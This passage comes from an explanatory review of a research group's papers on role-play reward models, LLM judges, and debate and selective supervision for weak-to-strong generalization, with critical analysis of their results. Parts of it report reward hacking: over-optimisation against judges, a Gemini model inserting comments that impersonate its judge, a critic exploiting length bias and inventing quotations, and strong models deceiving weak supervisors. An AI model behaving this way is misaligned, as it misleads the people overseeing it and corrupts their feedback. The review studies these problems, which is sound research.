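ChARM also used unlabelled data, as the SPACE models had. The group began with about 9,500 expert-labelled pairs and used the reward model to select high-confidence examples from 20,000 unlabelled ones. For low-confidence pairs, the group made the rejected reply clearly worse, for example by removing the character's gestures and expressions.

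ChARM improved on Bradley–Terry by 13% at ranking role-play preferences. The later ACL paper, *Act-Adaptive Margin* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested two versions of the margin more widely and reported smaller gains of 2.95% on general tasks and 4.85% on role-play. The larger gain on role-play is expected if the margin helps with ambiguity, but the difference is modest.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued in *CPO* that people judge partly by comparison, so scoring each reply separately gives an unstable reward. Their method, Comparative Policy Optimization, scores a group of replies against one another. This avoids having to define what a given score means for a particular character, although the best of several bad replies may still receive a high reward. They reported substantial improvements on two role-play tests, CharacterEval and CharacterBench, and on their own CharacterArena,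 which compares whole conversations. The CharacterArena result is weaker evidence because that test, like the training, relies on comparison.

### Models as judges

Most of these results depend on one model's evaluation of another, and people don't always agree with those evaluations. When GPT-4 compared PRO's replies with the human-preferred replies in HH-RLHF, it chose PRO's 55% of the time and the originals 41%. Human annotators judged the same examples, called 56% of them ties and split the rest almost evenly, 22.5% to 21.25%. The human result shows only that PRO matched the original replies, though Song and colleagues took both results as support for PRO.

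Diverse AI Feedback has stronger evidence from human judges, but its automatic scores are partly circular. Yu and colleagues used the same OpenAssistant reward model to calculate information gain and to grade the finished models, so any quirk in its scoring could have affected both the choice of feedback and the final grades. The human judges preferred the DPO model's answers to the datasets' reference answers in 78.2% of cases. That figure and the task-by-task results behind it are identical to those in the 2023 preprint. The group changed how it collected preference pairs after the preprint, so these results may describe the earlier model.

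Errors in a judge matter more when an LLM trains against it, because the LLM can learn to raise its score without giving better answers, a problem called over-optimisation. Yu and colleagues tracked both the training score and OpenAssistant's score during RLHF. With only one kind of feedback, OpenAssistant's score stopped following the training score early. Matched feedback delayed this. But both scores came from models, so the experiment can't show when people would have stopped seeing an improvement.

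*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) warns that AI feedback depends on the model that produces it, may not reflect human values and can be inconsistent on similar examples. In one of its 2026 role-play papers, Li's group also objected that an LLM judge gives too little detail about how unfamiliar users, characters or conversations affect a model's performance.

In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much more capable than the seven-billion-parameter models they helped train or grade. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to fill this role. The group studied this problem in its work on weak-to-strong generalization.

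## Debate and selective supervision for stronger models

Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Li published their two papers on supervising stronger models at AAAI, a large general AI conference, in 2025 and 2026.

### The weak-to-strong problem

RLHF depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. In the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen when people can't. For example, if a superhuman model writes a million lines of complicated code, nobody can reliably judge whether it is safe to run. The team studied this problem by analogy, using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

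The researchers first fine-tune the small model on correct answers and have it label new examples. They then fine-tune the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tune a copy of the large model on correct answers, which gives its ceiling. The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

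PGR is 0% if the large model does no better than its supervisor and 100% if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

The large model could learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would instead outperform its supervisor, because pre-training should already have given it most of the knowledge it needs, and the labels only have to draw that knowledge out. They called this weak-to-strong generalization. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. On OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT's reward models, large models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

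One remedy was a confidence loss, which lets the large model disagree with its supervisor. It replaces the weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the strong model's own answer

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the strong model judges it true. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65, so training favours "true". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, mixing the two judgments in this way raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

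Burns and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the analogy. GPT-4 learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, so its abilities may be easier to draw out than those of a superhuman model. A superhuman model may also be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 is at imitating a small model's errors.

### Debate as help for the supervisor

Burns and colleagues left the weak supervisor unchanged and tried to get more out of its labels. Scalable oversight instead helps people or weaker models judge the work of more capable ones. One such method, debate, assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Two instances of a model argue for opposing answers so that a weaker judge or learner can use their arguments.

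Lang, Huang and Li (2025) combined the two approaches in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their strong model was Qwen-14B and their weak model was Qwen-7B, open Alibaba models with 14 and 7 billion parameters. They considered GPT-2 too limited to use a stronger model's arguments.

Each debate concerned a question and a proposed answer, and lasted three turns. Debater A argued that the answer was correct, debater B argued that it was wrong and listed flaws in A's case, and A replied. In the group's example, the question is what people use to lift scrap iron, and the proposed answer is electromagnets. Debater B claims that electromagnets are too weak for lifting and only hold things in place. Lang and colleagues say A's reply convincingly exposes these false claims, but A only repeats that electromagnets lift magnetic materials and adds no evidence.

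The group generated four debates about each question with different random seeds and fine-tuned a separate Qwen-7B model on each set of transcripts, using correct labels. The four models then labelled new questions, again with the help of debates, and the group trained Qwen-14B on the average of their predictions.

On SciQ, a set of science questions, an ordinary Qwen-7B supervisor scored 90.0% and the fully supervised Qwen-14B scored 93.4%. Training with debate took Qwen-14B to 92.6%:

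PGR = (92.6 − 90.0) / (93.4 − 90.0) = 2.6 / 3.4 = 76.5%

Plain fine-tuning on the ordinary supervisor's labels reached 91.5%, a PGR of 44.1%. The other datasets were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CosmosQA (common-sense reading comprehension) and AnthropicHH (the human preference data the group had used to train PRO).

| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Plain fine-tuning | With debate | Ceiling | PGR, plain | PGR, debate |
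|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 44.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 51.3 | 69.2 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 30.4 | 56.5 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 35.0 | 70.0 |

Debate also beat the confidence loss on all four datasets. That loss barely helped here, and Lang and colleagues suggested this was because their two models were too close in size.

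### How much debate added

The PGR figures look much larger than the accuracy gains behind them. Debate improved on plain fine-tuning by 1.1 points on SciQ and by 0.6 or 0.7 on the other datasets. Because the gap between the two Qwen models was only two to four points, a small change in accuracy produced a large change in PGR. Lang and colleagues give no error ranges, so some of these differences could be noise, although debate scored higher every time.

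AnthropicHH was the dataset closest to alignment, but its result means very little. Its 70% PGR reflects a rise in accuracy from 48.8% to 50.2%. Random guessing would score about 50% on a balanced two-way task, which would be a PGR of about 60%. Even Qwen-14B trained on correct labels reached only 50.8%, so neither model had learned to predict the preferences.

Lang and colleagues compared debate with two other kinds of scalable oversight. In consultancy, one instance of the strong model argues for an answer chosen at random, so it defends the wrong one half the time. In market-making, the strong model argues against whichever answer the weak model currently favours.

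| Source of the labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 91.5 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| Market-making | 91.6 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Debate, one weak model | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Debate, four weak models sharing one set of transcripts | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
| Debate, four weak models with different transcripts | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |

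With one weak model, debate was at most 0.2 points better than plain fine-tuning and no better on AnthropicHH. Its results were also close to those of consultancy and market-making. Most of the improvement came from combining four models that had read different debates. Lang and colleagues concluded that variety among the arguments was the key, and four models that read the same transcripts did worse, which supports this conclusion. But they did not test four weak models that had read no debates, so it is unclear how much an ensemble would have helped without debate.

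It is also unclear how much of the gain came from weak-to-strong generalization. Debate may have made the labels more accurate, and more accurate labels improve a student even if it never outperforms its supervisor. The results don't include the accuracy of the debate-trained supervisors, which would separate the two effects.

### An earlier attempt

Lang and colleagues presented their work as the first to show that combining scalable oversight with weak-to-strong training improves results on OpenAI's benchmarks. In February 2024, 11 months before they posted it, a team at Beijing Jiaotong University had tried such combinations on SciQ. Lang and colleagues do not cite the team's paper, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

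Sang and colleagues also used debates between Qwen models, with two 7-billion-parameter debaters and a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, but debate did not help. The student scored 82.6% without debate and between 81.9% and 82.2% after one, two or three rounds. The supervisor's labels also became less accurate. In one case, the supervisor correctly rejected "hydrogen" as the subject of organic chemistry when asked directly, but accepted it after reading the debate. Sang and colleagues thought that the long arguments were too much for such a small model, and that debate might be poorly suited to questions with definite answers.

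Sang and colleagues succeeded with another method, in which the larger model supplied background information instead of arguments. The student's accuracy rose to 84.8%, and combining the labels from 11 runs raised it to 85.1%. They had therefore already combined scalable oversight, an ensemble and weak-to-strong training successfully, so the claim by Lang and colleagues to be first is too broad. Lang and colleagues may still have been the first to make debate work in this setting. They used a more capable supervisor, which Sang and colleagues had expected to help, and, unlike the earlier team, fine-tuned it on the transcripts.

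### Extra turns and later debate studies

Lang and colleagues tried debates of up to six turns on SciQ and AnthropicHH and found that accuracy fell after three turns. They attributed the drop to Qwen-14B's difficulty following its instructions as the transcripts grew longer.

Studies with newer models suggest this is only part of the explanation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. For the three pairs where debate helped, the critic's opening message accounted for almost all the benefit, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Lang and colleagues never tried fewer than three turns, so their third turn may have been unnecessary.

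Debate beat consultancy on those three pairs by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It made no clear difference on the other two. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes one failure in which the critic correctly identified that a program gave the wrong output for an input of 0, but the judge accepted the program based on a special case that wasn't in the code.

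These conditions may help to explain the small gains with Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B, since the weaker model had little to learn from the stronger one. But Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs is a small sample and that their test for when debate will help does not apply directly to debates with assigned sides, which Lang and colleagues used. One of the three gains also shrank from 14 to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions.

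*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), used debate to train a Gemini model on mathematics. A weaker model judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers. Without a critic, the Gemini model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell. Its accuracy held up when it trained with a critic. An extra round of rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. Extra turns may therefore matter most when the judge can't solve the problem alone. The supervisors trained by Lang and colleagues already answered 90% of SciQ questions correctly without any debate.

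Kenton and colleagues reported a PGR of 45%, which again corresponds to a small gain in peak accuracy, from 72.6% to 74.7%. They considered the lasting accuracy more important. Their results also complicate the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias towards long arguments, until they limited the length of its messages. It also made up quotations with the weakened judge. They cite Lang and colleagues and note that the Qwen supervisors in that study learned from the debates, whereas their own Gemini judge stayed fixed.

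### Letting the strong model label some questions itself

In the group's other paper, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) argue that when the strong model can already answer a question correctly, a weak label can only do harm. They trained a classifier to estimate P(IK), short for "the probability that I know". When the estimate is above 0.8, the strong model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on an adjusted version of the weak label.

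To train the classifier, the group had Qwen-14B answer science exam questions from the ARC dataset, then labeled each question "known" if the answer was right and "unknown" if it was wrong. The method therefore needs correct answers for ARC, but not for the target task.

Lang and colleagues give six examples from SciQ to show that harder problems get lower scores. The classifier gave 99.6% to "cancer" as the disease that occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated, and 12.7% to "respiratory sacs" as the name of the little sacs at the end of the bronchioles. But the three high-scoring examples all contain correct answers and the three low-scoring ones all contain answers that are close but wrong, so the examples can't show whether the classifier detects the model's knowledge or just how plausible the proposed answer looks.

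The adjustment of the weak labels comes from the group's dialogue research. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection*, with Huang and Li among the authors, wanted bots to recognise requests outside the intents they had been trained on. Developers often create artificial examples of such requests by distorting real ones. When the group had people check 1,000 of these, up to 39% still expressed a known intent, so labelling them all "unknown" taught the bot mistakes. The solution was to mix each example's label with those of similar examples:

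new label = α × original label + (1 − α) × weighted average of the other labels

The more similar another example is, the more its label counts. The 2026 paper uses the same formula and cites the 2022 paper, although the technique comes from older work on semi-supervised learning. The group raised α, the weight on the original label, from 0.11 in 2022 to 0.9 in 2026, so the other examples' share of the new label fell from 89% to 10%. With the 2026 value, if a weak label gives an answer a 40% chance of being correct and the labels of similar questions average 90%, the new label is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45.

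The group tested the method with Qwen-14B as the student and two supervisors, GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B. The table compares its PGR with that of the best competing method on each task.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Best competitor | Selective method | Accuracy gain over best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 45.99 | 60.98 | 64.81 | 1.10 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.92 | 5.52 | 14.92 | 2.35 |
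| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.37 | 30.73 | 35.21 | 1.01 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.79 | 60.42 | 70.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.56 | 40.13 | 40.67 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.15 | 36.07 | 44.57 | 0.90 |

The selective method came first in all six comparisons, but its lead on BoolQ with the Qwen supervisor was negligible. Lang and colleagues compare the method mainly with the confidence loss, which scored 32.85 in that comparison, and this makes the improvement look larger. Still, no competitor was reliable across tasks. The competitor that did best on SciQ with the Qwen supervisor recovered only 9.44% of the gap on CosmosQA.

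Some of the improvement came from the extra training on ARC. In one ablation, the group trained the classifier alongside the main task but used weak labels for every question. With the Qwen supervisor, this raised accuracy on SciQ from 88.10% with plain fine-tuning to 89.98%, about three-quarters of the gain from the full method, which reached 90.60%. On CosmosQA the same change produced about a third of the full gain, so choosing between labels mattered more there.

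### When the classifier is wrong about what the model knows

The method can help with future models only if the classifier works on unfamiliar and harder tasks. Lang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a question the model can answer higher than one it can't, which would be 50% by chance.

| Test questions | Classifier trained on the same dataset | Classifier trained on ARC |
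|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 92.14 | 89.34 |
| BoolQ | 85.08 | 79.02 |
| CosmosQA | 88.01 | 79.92 |
| Winogrande (common-sense reasoning) | 73.43 | 63.55 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.27 | 47.73 |

The classifier transferred well from ARC to SciQ, another science dataset, and fairly well to reading comprehension. On GSM8K it scored slightly below chance. Lang and colleagues still claim that P(IK) generalizes across tasks and difficulties, and include mathematics among their examples. Their results support a narrower claim, since the classifier did worst on the two datasets they describe as much harder than the rest. They did not try the full training method on either of those datasets.

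The two papers also make different assumptions about the strong model. In the debate paper, Lang and colleagues treat it as capable but untrustworthy and warn that it might mislead its supervisor on purpose, so it needs an opponent. The selective method uses the strong model's answers as training labels, with no outside check, whenever the classifier is confident. Lang and colleagues acknowledge part of this risk, citing evidence that strong models can deceive weak ones, and say that the classifier might not be fully robust.

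### Superhuman models and AI risk

In both papers, Lang, Huang and Li expect future models to surpass humans, who will then be able to supervise them only weakly. In the debate paper, they warn that this "would weaken the safety of future AI systems", because a model trained on inaccurate feedback may learn to exploit or tamper with its reward. In the selective paper, they call for more attention to "alignment reliability". They do not predict when superhuman models will arrive.

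They also acknowledge how far their experiments are from that situation. In both papers the strong and weak models differ only in size, whereas future models may also differ in reasoning and planning. In the debate paper they suggest repeating the work with larger, more advanced models, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.

These are joint statements by three authors, and neither paper identifies who wrote which part. Li does not appear to have discussed AI risk in any public talk or interview.
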